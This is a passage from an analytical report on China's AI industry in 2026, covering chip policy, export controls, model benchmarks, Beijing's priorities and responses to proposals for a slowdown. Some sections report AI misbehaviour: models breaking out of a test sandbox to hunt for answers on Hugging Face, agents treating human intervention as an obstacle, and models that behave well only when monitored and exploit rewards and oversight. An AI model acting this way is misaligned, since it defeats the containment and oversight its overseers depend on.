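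The account relies on anonymous sources and describes encouragement rather than an order. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia, which limited the damage. It updated its older V3 model in August and December 2025 and released its next generation, V4, in April 2026, 11 months after R2 was due. DeepSeek may have changed its plans for other reasons too, so 11 months is more of an upper limit than an estimate of the delay.

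### Which chips the 2026 models used

V4 runs on Chinese chips, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of its training used them. In V4's technical report, DeepSeek said it had verified, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, one of its methods for spreading the model across many chips, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), but that doesn't mean it trained the whole model on both. Huawei said its processors had played a role in training, but the split between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown, Quartz (2026) reported. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips inside China despite the export ban. Reuters could not find out how the official knew.

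The switch to Chinese chips is much further along for inference than for training. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that four Chinese chipmakers had products ready to run V4 on the day it came out, which only Nvidia had managed before. But the South China Morning Post noted around the same time that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

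Huawei has since made some progress on training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a Huawei-led team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for the job. Post-training adjusts the behaviour of an existing model and usually takes far less compute than pre-training, in which V4 learned from more than 32 trillion tokens. The result shows that Huawei's chips can handle a demanding training job, but it does not yet show that a developer can use them to build a leading model from scratch.

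Moonshot's Kimi K3 was China's most talked-about model of 2026. Nvidia chips in data centres abroad were crucial to developing it, according to a report by The Information cited in Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

### What a slower chip costs

A simple formula gives the minimum length of a training run:

time = total operations / (number of chips × effective operations per second per chip)

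A training run of 10²⁵ operations is a realistic size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, its model of January 2026. If a developer has 10,000 chips, each with an effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100), the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finishes the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

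| Chips | Effective operations per second per chip | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 58 days |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days |
| 750 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 386 days |

Using chips that are half as fast adds only a month, and a developer can avoid that delay if it has enough chips to use twice as many. Doing so doubles electricity use if each slower chip draws as much power as a faster one.

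The formula also leaves out failures and software work, which seem to have been DeepSeek's real problem. If faults waste a fifth of the slower cluster's time, a 58-day run takes 72 days. If engineers first spend three months rewriting software for the new chips, the preparation takes longer than the training. If the run then fails and the developer starts again on Nvidia chips, all that time is lost. Developers also run many experiments before the final run, and with chips half as fast, they can do only half as many in the same time.

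### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

Chinese officials have mostly limited foreign chips through private guidance and import approvals. In 2025 they asked technology companies to justify their orders of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under the US rules, according to SemiWiki. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. It is unclear how strictly they apply this rule a year later, though the 15th Five-Year Plan also calls for government buyers to purchase more domestic products. The data-centre rule probably affects the rollout of AI more than the development of the strongest models, because the leading private developers mostly use chips they have bought or rented themselves.

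Import approvals affect those developers more directly. In late 2026 Beijing was still urging firms to use Chinese chips and had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The H200 is much stronger than the H20 and about as fast as an H100 in raw calculation.

The blocked H200s would have added about 13% to the total compute available to Chinese AI companies at the end of 2026, enough for 60 clusters like the first one in the table. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put that total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026).

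Beijing has reason to accept this loss, because if companies can buy Nvidia chips freely, few will put up with the faults in Huawei's chips, and Huawei will have fewer customers to help it find and fix them. The policy makes developers bear part of the burden of building a Chinese chip industry.

### Separating American controls from Chinese policy

US export controls have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China since 2022, so Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries or used smuggled ones. Jeong cites a think tank's estimates that chips rented abroad provide about 24% of Chinese companies' AI compute and smuggled chips about 22%.

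A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits such renting by requiring data centres outside the United States to get a licence before giving a Chinese company more compute than about 750 H100s provide. As the table shows, a developer with that many chips would need more than a year for one training run of 10²⁵ operations. The limit leaves enough compute for serving customers and small experiments, but effectively rules out training a frontier model.

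Before the rule, the think tank expected Chinese companies' total compute to reach 8.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the companies lose all the rented chips and replace none, they will have 6 million. Their compute would still grow, but without the rule it would probably have reached that level seven or eight months earlier, assuming steady growth during the year.

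Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of his company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. According to a Reuters report summarised by the Taiwanese site yam News, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to compute abroad. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until mid-2027. People close to the company said Chinese data centres could not fill the gap.

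Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release may slip to early 2027 or later. One insider said this is partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

Executives publicly blame Washington but can't easily complain about Beijing's chip policy, so their public statements probably understate Beijing's role. The claim that Chinese pressure delayed R2, for example, came from anonymous sources.

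Even with full information, the two policies would be hard to separate, because a Chinese developer can legally get a foreign chip only if both governments allow it. Washington had licensed some H200 sales, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong needed only Beijing's approval. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, so Beijing's approval would no longer be enough for new orders.

US export controls and China's self-reliance policy also affect each other. Beijing pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei partly because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips. Without that push, DeepSeek would presumably have trained R2 on Nvidia chips from the start, so in a narrow sense Chinese policy caused the delay. The export controls also send customers to Chinese chipmakers, which helps self-reliance, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips those firms can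 produce. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who says that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

DeepSeek has acknowledged the shortage. When it released V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, it said the price could fall considerably once Huawei delivered its Ascend 950 chips in large numbers, according to Index.vn (2026). A shortage of Chinese chips was holding back rollout in this case as well.

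### Did scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some people argue that chip shortages helped Chinese developers by forcing them to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's models offer some support for this. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many calculations per token as V3.2 and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of the text, according to openclaweco. In principle, the same chip could process almost four times as many tokens. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence also describes Chinese firms as taking a leaner approach than American labs and giving up some performance.

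But DeepSeek's interest in efficiency is older than the chip shortage. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had long worked on making its data centres faster because tiny delays can cost a trader money. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that High-Flyer had already acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the US restricted them. So the fund learned to use chips well while it had plenty of the most advanced AI chips then available.

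The efficiency advantage may also be smaller than it looks. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared V4-Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek sets its own prices, so these figures partly reflect how much profit it wants to make.

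Distillation is another possible reason for low costs. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies involved. The House Homeland Security Committee also concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits its own design. If distillation did contribute, Chinese developers' costs were low partly because American companies had already paid for some of the compute.

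A shortage of chips may well have led developers to look for more efficient methods sooner. But these methods also work on large clusters, so a developer with more chips could still train a stronger model. American competitors can also use DeepSeek's methods because DeepSeek publishes them.

### How far Chinese models are behind

By most independent measurements, the best Chinese models in 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro, published in May, is the most thorough. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, which CAISI chose before it saw the results. Two of the benchmarks had never been public, so developers could not have trained on them.

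CAISI used a method from school exams, which treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. V4-Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months.

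CAISI's results call for some caution because it belongs to a government that competes with China, but its use of unpublished tests probably explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

This also makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index in April. Bloomberg Intelligence found 9% in May and 6% in June, so its figures and Stanford's clearly measure different things. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap had shrunk to about 3% by October. On an easy test, a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress.

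Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, rivaled the best American models in some tests but fell well behind them in hacking. It beat the newest American models in Arena's test of web design and programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). British and American government testers then had it carry out a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, it failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded about 20 times. These tests covered only hacking, so they don't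 show that Kimi K3 is equally far behind in other work.

Measurements differ on whether the gap has narrowed since 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, had moved closer to the frontier in cyber skills. But Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models had fallen slightly further behind in general ability. They compared open models with closed ones, which is not strictly a comparison between China and the United States, although many of the best open models are Chinese.

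| What the testers compared | Earlier gap | Latest gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber skills, open and closed models | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, 2026 | Clark |
| General ability, open and closed models | 3 months, October 2025 | 4 months, January–May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson |
| General ability, Chinese and US models | – | 8 months, April 2026 | CAISI |
| Performance, Chinese and US models | 10–15%, average of previous year | 6%, June 2026 | ChinaTechNews |

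Epoch AI's scores compare the countries more directly. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored a little under eight points higher than DeepSeek's V3.2. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by about the same margin. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese models have therefore improved about as fast as American ones. They seem to have caught up somewhat on particular skills, but there is no clear sign that the overall gap has closed.

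Most of these measurements date from July 2026 or earlier. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a Mozilla estimate from September. After the new US rule, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

### What would have happened without the self-reliance goals?

If Beijing had let companies buy any chip that US export controls allowed, DeepSeek would probably have released R2 or a similar model sooner, and developers would have had several hundred thousand more H200s in late 2026. The strongest Chinese models might then have arrived some months earlier.

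The delay at DeepSeek probably held back the country's best model at any given time by less than it held back DeepSeek. While DeepSeek struggled with Huawei's chips, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu kept releasing models, and some of these companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad. This may be why the R2 delay is hard to see in the national figures.

But without the pressure to buy at home, Chinese developers would also have entered November 2026 with fewer usable Chinese chips. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and its share would surely have been higher without that pressure, so the new US rule would have hurt more. For now, the extra Chinese chips help mostly with inference. A developer that uses them to serve customers can keep its scarce Nvidia chips for training, so even a chip that is poor at training can help build a stronger model.

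The argument that self-reliance speeds up progress depends on whether Chinese chips can soon be used for training too. Moonshot may provide a test, because it was planning talks in November about training on Chinese chips. If it can build Kimi K4 on them without a long delay, the earlier losses will look more worthwhile. If it has to wait for compute in Europe instead, Chinese developers will have taken those losses without yet getting a replacement for Nvidia's chips in training, where they need one most.

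## Does Beijing want the most capable AI, or wider use of the AI it has?

China's published policy is mostly about using AI and contains little about building the world's most capable models. Some analysts think this reflects the government's actual priorities, while others suspect it has a less public plan to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The public evidence fits the first view better, but the state also supports some AGI research and has refused to slow frontier development.

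AGI usually means an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence would outperform people at nearly everything. Chinese documents are ambiguous on this point because the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many subjects. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions "exploring pathways towards general AI", which may mean something more modest than a foreign reader would assume.

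The two goals would put different pressure on developers. If officials reward useful applications, a company can satisfy them with a model six months behind the best, as long as it works in steelworks and tax offices. A company has to use its chips for training if officials reward the strongest model instead. In that case, the state would also have a reason to concentrate scarce chips in one or two companies rather than let every province build its own computing centre.

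### Is there a hidden push for AGI?

Sheehan notes that the State Council, in its AI Plus opinions, does not name AGI as the source of the changes it promises and gives fairly little attention to frontier development. He also quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat: "The next stage of generative AI isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!"

Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, also said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI Plus emphasises spreading and adopting AI rather than developing AGI, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that he was speaking to an international audience, alongside executives from Tencent and Moonshot. Describing China's aims modestly to that audience is also good diplomacy.

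Julian Gewirtz, a historian who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, and other analysts have asked whether Beijing's public focus on applications hides an effort to build AGI. Sheehan finds the question reasonable and says nobody can rule it out. But he argues that China has limited money, chips, talent and official attention, and that AI Plus will be the party's largest effort to direct them in the coming years. If the party directs them toward applications, then applications are probably its top priority.

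This argument is stronger than the absence of the word AGI, since a secret programme wouldn't appear in a public document anyway. AI Plus can't be only a cover story, because thousands of local officials act on it. The money districts spend on office space for one-person companies can't go to training runs, but a secret programme wouldn't need that money. It would need a few thousand researchers and a large share of the best chips, which the central government could arrange without telling officials in Longgang or Wuxi.

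William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue that the state already backs AGI research, partly through approaches other than large language models. In Wuhan, for example, state-backed researchers are working on AI that learns from the physical world and from the life of the city. On this view, putting AI into streets and factories is one way to reach AGI, so a government that promotes wide use may also be pursuing AGI.

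Some party writing supports part of this. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay for a magazine published by the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) describes China's millions of manufacturers as a testing ground where AI gets "smarter the more it is used". He wants China to move from following other countries' breakthroughs to leading. He thinks demand from industry should help it find a path that relies less on adding more chips and electricity. But he describes AI as a tool of production and rejects the idea of building an independent mind. A party writer can therefore want both wide use and technological leadership without making AGI the goal.

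The Chinese state backs AGI research, but governments fund many kinds of research that never become national priorities, so this backing does not show how important AGI is to Beijing. Better evidence of a serious AGI push would be a large block of advanced chips reserved for one project, or leading researchers moving from private companies into state laboratories, but neither has come to light.

Chinese companies are much more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese developers now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence,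 and he suspects this shapes how they think about risk. A developer that expects AI to level off near human ability has less reason to fear losing control of it.

So the state doesn't have to order these companies to pursue AGI. They have commercial reasons to try, so it only has to leave them free to do so. The companies are less sure they can succeed. In January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China's AI sector was too stretched to rival the American leaders, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

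### Why a government might prefer wide use

A government that wants national power could still put using AI widely ahead of building the most capable models. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the weak results of the DeepSeek installations, has researched more than ten general-purpose technologies and argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that such technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI is similar, the country that uses it best will gain more than the country that invents the strongest version a few months earlier.

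Ding considers the possibility that AI is different because it could speed up its own development, which is the central question in the debate. If AI can soon do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading, and a government that had used its chips for factory inspection would regret it. If progress stays gradual, that government will have more productive factories and can copy the most advanced models later.

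AI Plus looks like the work of people who expect gradual progress. Some Chinese scholars go further and doubt that the frontier race has brought much economic benefit. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports an essay by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that huge spending on AI has raised efficiency mostly among software developers and data-centre operators, and that other industries, especially in the United States, have gained little. His argument supports spreading AI more widely, although Chinese companies also report few benefits so far.

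The choice is less clear in science, which the State Council put first among the six fields of AI Plus. Sheehan thinks this may be the most important part of the plan, but says he doesn't know what is holding this research back. A laboratory that uses AI to design materials or drugs may benefit from a much stronger model, unlike a hotel that uses AI to handle bookings. If AI for science becomes the campaign's main success, even officials who care only about applications will have a reason to want better frontier models.

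### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In 2026 American AI companies, rather than the US government, asked China to help slow frontier development. In June Anthropic called on major developers to slow or pause this work, warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed him.

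Chinese officials replied within days. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that on the weekend of 12–13 September, the minister of state security published an essay naming six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance.

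These statements are compatible. A security minister who fears for the regime has more reason to control who uses AI and what it tells them than to slow research, especially if he thinks falling behind the United States is also a security risk.

Many Chinese commentators also distrusted the proposal because of who was making it. Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on chips (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). A Fudan University centre had raised a commercial motive in June, noting in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock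 market listing days before it called for a pause.

These are fair reasons to doubt the terms of the offer, but not to doubt the danger, since a company can have a financial interest in a correct warning. Amodei's wish to preserve an American lead was a more practical obstacle, because China would have had to accept permanent second place in return for a safety benefit that both countries would share. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) had already argued in July that a country that has nearly caught up is unlikely to agree to slow down.

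China's refusal is weak evidence that its government is racing for AGI, because a government that only wanted cheap AI for its factories would also resist foreign limits on its companies. China was also not alone in refusing. On the day Guo spoke, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews dates the agreement on the dialogue to 26 September and says the next session was due in November. Also on 26 September, China's foreign ministry issued a friendly statement on a smaller matter, saying it "attaches importance" to Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch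 from AI* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of the incident mechanism is unclear. The two leaders have discussed safety, but neither government has promised to build stronger models more slowly.

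### What the party says about losing control

Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger that worries Amodei. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a trusted tool and must always remain under human control. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen Zhimin 陈志敏, 2026), a People's Daily article on the speech, quotes those lines and also says China will speed up breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology before 2030. In Chen's account, the government sees no conflict between keeping control and advancing faster.

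A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary that applied this thinking to an accident. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026) compares the models to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary accepts that loss of control is a real risk, and concludes that countries should speed up AI governance while they develop AI, but must not refuse to develop it.

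The journal itself went further on 16 November, when it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers, jacquesthibs adds, may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

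The article's proposals are milder than its warning. It calls for red lines, monitoring and emergency plans, but also for giving industry reasonable room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, it suggests they start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That might build trust over several years, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement if Anthropic's two-year estimate is right.

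Vague language from top leaders can still affect companies. One participant in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on Xi's speech says officials and academics at the Shanghai conference used careful wording that signaled broad ambitions, which companies then interpret and may benefit from following. A company could respond to "always under human control" by limiting its agents, or it could repeat the phrase in a press release without limiting them.

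### Chinese voices for and against more caution

The clearest Chinese argument against a slowdown came from advisers rather than officials. Panellists discussed the American proposals at an AI governance forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, and the South China Morning Post reported their remarks the next day. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him arguing against holding back AI because of "one concern or another".

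Gao would, however, accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which could produce such systems. The two men disagree strongly about the general pace of AI, but less about recursive self-improvement, which Amodei considers the most dangerous development.

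Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, pointed out that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross such limits. If so, a rule like Gao's would take effect only after someone had built the dangerous system, unless regulators also restricted the research leading up to it. Restricting that research would bring the rule closer to the slowdown Gao rejects.

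Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident, since their notification mechanism could not work without a shared definition. One weakness of the aviation comparison is that investigators can usually study a crashed aircraft and correct the fault in others, but the worst accident that *Qiushi* describes might leave nobody able to correct anything.

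None of these people was announcing government policy, and Xinhua's report on the forum does not mention Gao's remarks. It quotes Harry Shum (沈向洋), who chairs the host university's council, as saying that the question for AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. Still, Gao's view is close to the foreign ministry's, and an adviser of his rank is unlikely to contradict official policy in public.

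Other Chinese scientists want more caution. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a People's Daily commentator an interview about superintelligence. China Daily published it as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the words "Better slow than sorry". Zeng is a researcher, so the interview did not commit the government to anything. But the fact that a state newspaper published it shows that Chinese scientists can publicly argue for going slowly.

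In November, Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed four limits for AI agents. They may plan, improve themselves, and use resources and tools, but they may not rewrite their final goals, approve their own upgrades, create a cycle of endless expansion, or widen their own permissions. Song Yajuan (宋雅娟, 2026), in *如何给智能体划边界？*, reports that Fang sees no evidence of conscious AI but thinks an agent can be dangerous without consciousness, because if its goal outweighs its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and look for a way around it.

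Some of the more cautious experts also have access to officials. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's AI Safety and Development Association gives a formal platform to the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue, an important outside adviser to the State Council. This access does not necessarily give them influence over the pace of research, and the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions after the association had formed.

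Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that if the scientists' warnings were propaganda meant to persuade other countries to slow down, they would be badly executed, since the warnings have mainly affected opinion inside China. A more ordinary reason for caution is that publishers may select which warnings to collect. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for example, gathers many Chinese warnings, including one about human extinction, but MIRI is an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence. Its collection shows that the concern exists in China, but not how common it is.

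### Does a focus on applications reduce the risk?

If China mainly wants useful products, its developers might seem less likely to build a model that escapes human control. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, because it happened while OpenAI was testing the limits of its strongest models. A developer that only adapted older models for hospitals would run fewer such tests, and any model it lost control of would be less powerful.

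But China's focus on applications has not left its developers far behind the frontier. Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports that executives and investors at one event saw China as ahead in getting AI to ordinary users. A manager at Alibaba's cloud business said there that Chinese models were only "100 days behind" American ones. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and independent testers have mostly found a gap of four to eight months. Even an eight-month gap would leave little time to learn from an accident at an American company before Chinese models had similar abilities.

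Serving more users takes chips away from training, but it also earns money to buy more chips. The net effect on training depends on whether money or chips are scarcer. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute. One uses 70 for training and 30 for serving customers, while the other uses 40 for training and 60 for customers. Each unit used for customers earns enough in a year to buy half a unit of new compute, and both developers use all their new compute for training.

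| Compute used for training | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research focus, chips freely on sale | 70 | 85 | 100 | 115 |
| Application focus, chips freely on sale | 40 | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| Research focus, at most 10 new units a year | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Application focus, at most 10 new units a year | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

If chips are freely on sale, the application-focused developer catches up in two years and then has more compute for training. If both developers can buy only ten units a year, it never catches up, because it can't spend its extra revenue on more chips. Chinese developers are closer to the second case because of the chip shortage, so for now wide use probably slows the training of their strongest models somewhat. The effect is weaker than in the table, because developers can serve many customers with Chinese-made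 chips that they would hardly use for training.

If the chip shortage eases, the same applications would start to speed up training, because their revenue could buy chips. Any safety benefit from the focus on applications therefore depends on a shortage that the government is trying to end.

Demand for applications also affects which abilities developers work on. A factory manager will pay more for an agent that can run a production line overnight than for one that needs constant supervision. Developers build such agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and gets a reward for good results. According to Song, Fang blames this method for much of the risk because it favours results over how the model achieves them and can weaken its safety constraints. A campaign for useful agents may therefore encourage the training he fears most. Coding agents, which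 MIIT is also promoting, can help developers build the next model.

Wide use also creates risks. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in every million tasks, 1,000 users who each give it ten tasks a day would see about one such mistake every 100 days. With 10 million users, there would be about 100 a day. Some of these mistakes could do lasting harm in a hospital or a power grid, though most would come nowhere near threatening human survival.

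Fan Yaolin (范尧林, 2026) explains in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* that agents make this worse because their mistakes can spread. A chatbot's mistake may stay in the conversation, but an agent with access to other systems can send a wrong command through them until nobody can tell which step caused the damage. Fan works at a research centre under MIIT, the ministry that has set many of the rollout targets. He would welcome AGI only if people could observe, trace and restrain what it does.

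He also rejects building the system first and adding guardrails later. He warns that a model may behave well because it has information that it is being monitored, and that a habit of exploiting flaws in its rewards can develop into exploiting the oversight. An attacker needs to find only one path that the guardrails don't cover. His argument applies to an AI Plus project in a city government as much as to a frontier laboratory, because both can give a model permissions before anyone understands how it will use them.

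Early use can still make later systems safer if companies and regulators learn how agents fail while the agents are fairly weak and used in places like warehouses, where a fault does less harm than in an army's command system. This requires users to report failures and officials to be willing to withdraw products that fail. But an official who has promised a 70% penetration rate by 2027 has a reason not to report failures or withdraw products.

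## Which state rules slow AI down, and by how much?

Chinese rules on AI have mostly delayed products rather than the training of stronger models. The longest industry-wide delay came in 2023, when the CAC kept chatbots from the general public for about five and a half months. Chinese developers now seem to get approval much more easily, although official waiting times are hard to find. The CAC can still hold a service back, and it is unclear what would make it do so on a large scale again.

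| Rule | Status | Main risks | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, with filing | Binding since August 2023 | Banned political content, discrimination, violations of personal rights | About five and a half months for public chatbots in 2023 |
| Opinions on AI agents | Issued May 2026, not binding in themselves | Leaked data, unauthorised actions, loss of control | None documented |
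| Rules on AI companions | Binding since July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to minors and older people | None documented |
| General AI law | Not passed | – | None |

### The 2023 hold on chatbots

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese technology companies quickly built rivals but were not free to offer them to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, but people needed an invitation to use it until Baidu opened it to the general public on 31 August, 24 weeks later.

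The CAC spent part of this time writing rules. It published a draft in April, and DigiChina notes that the government revised the rules significantly before they took effect on 15 August. For example, the draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is impossible for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The final version calls for effective measures to make the data more accurate.

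The final rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without going through the filing process. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

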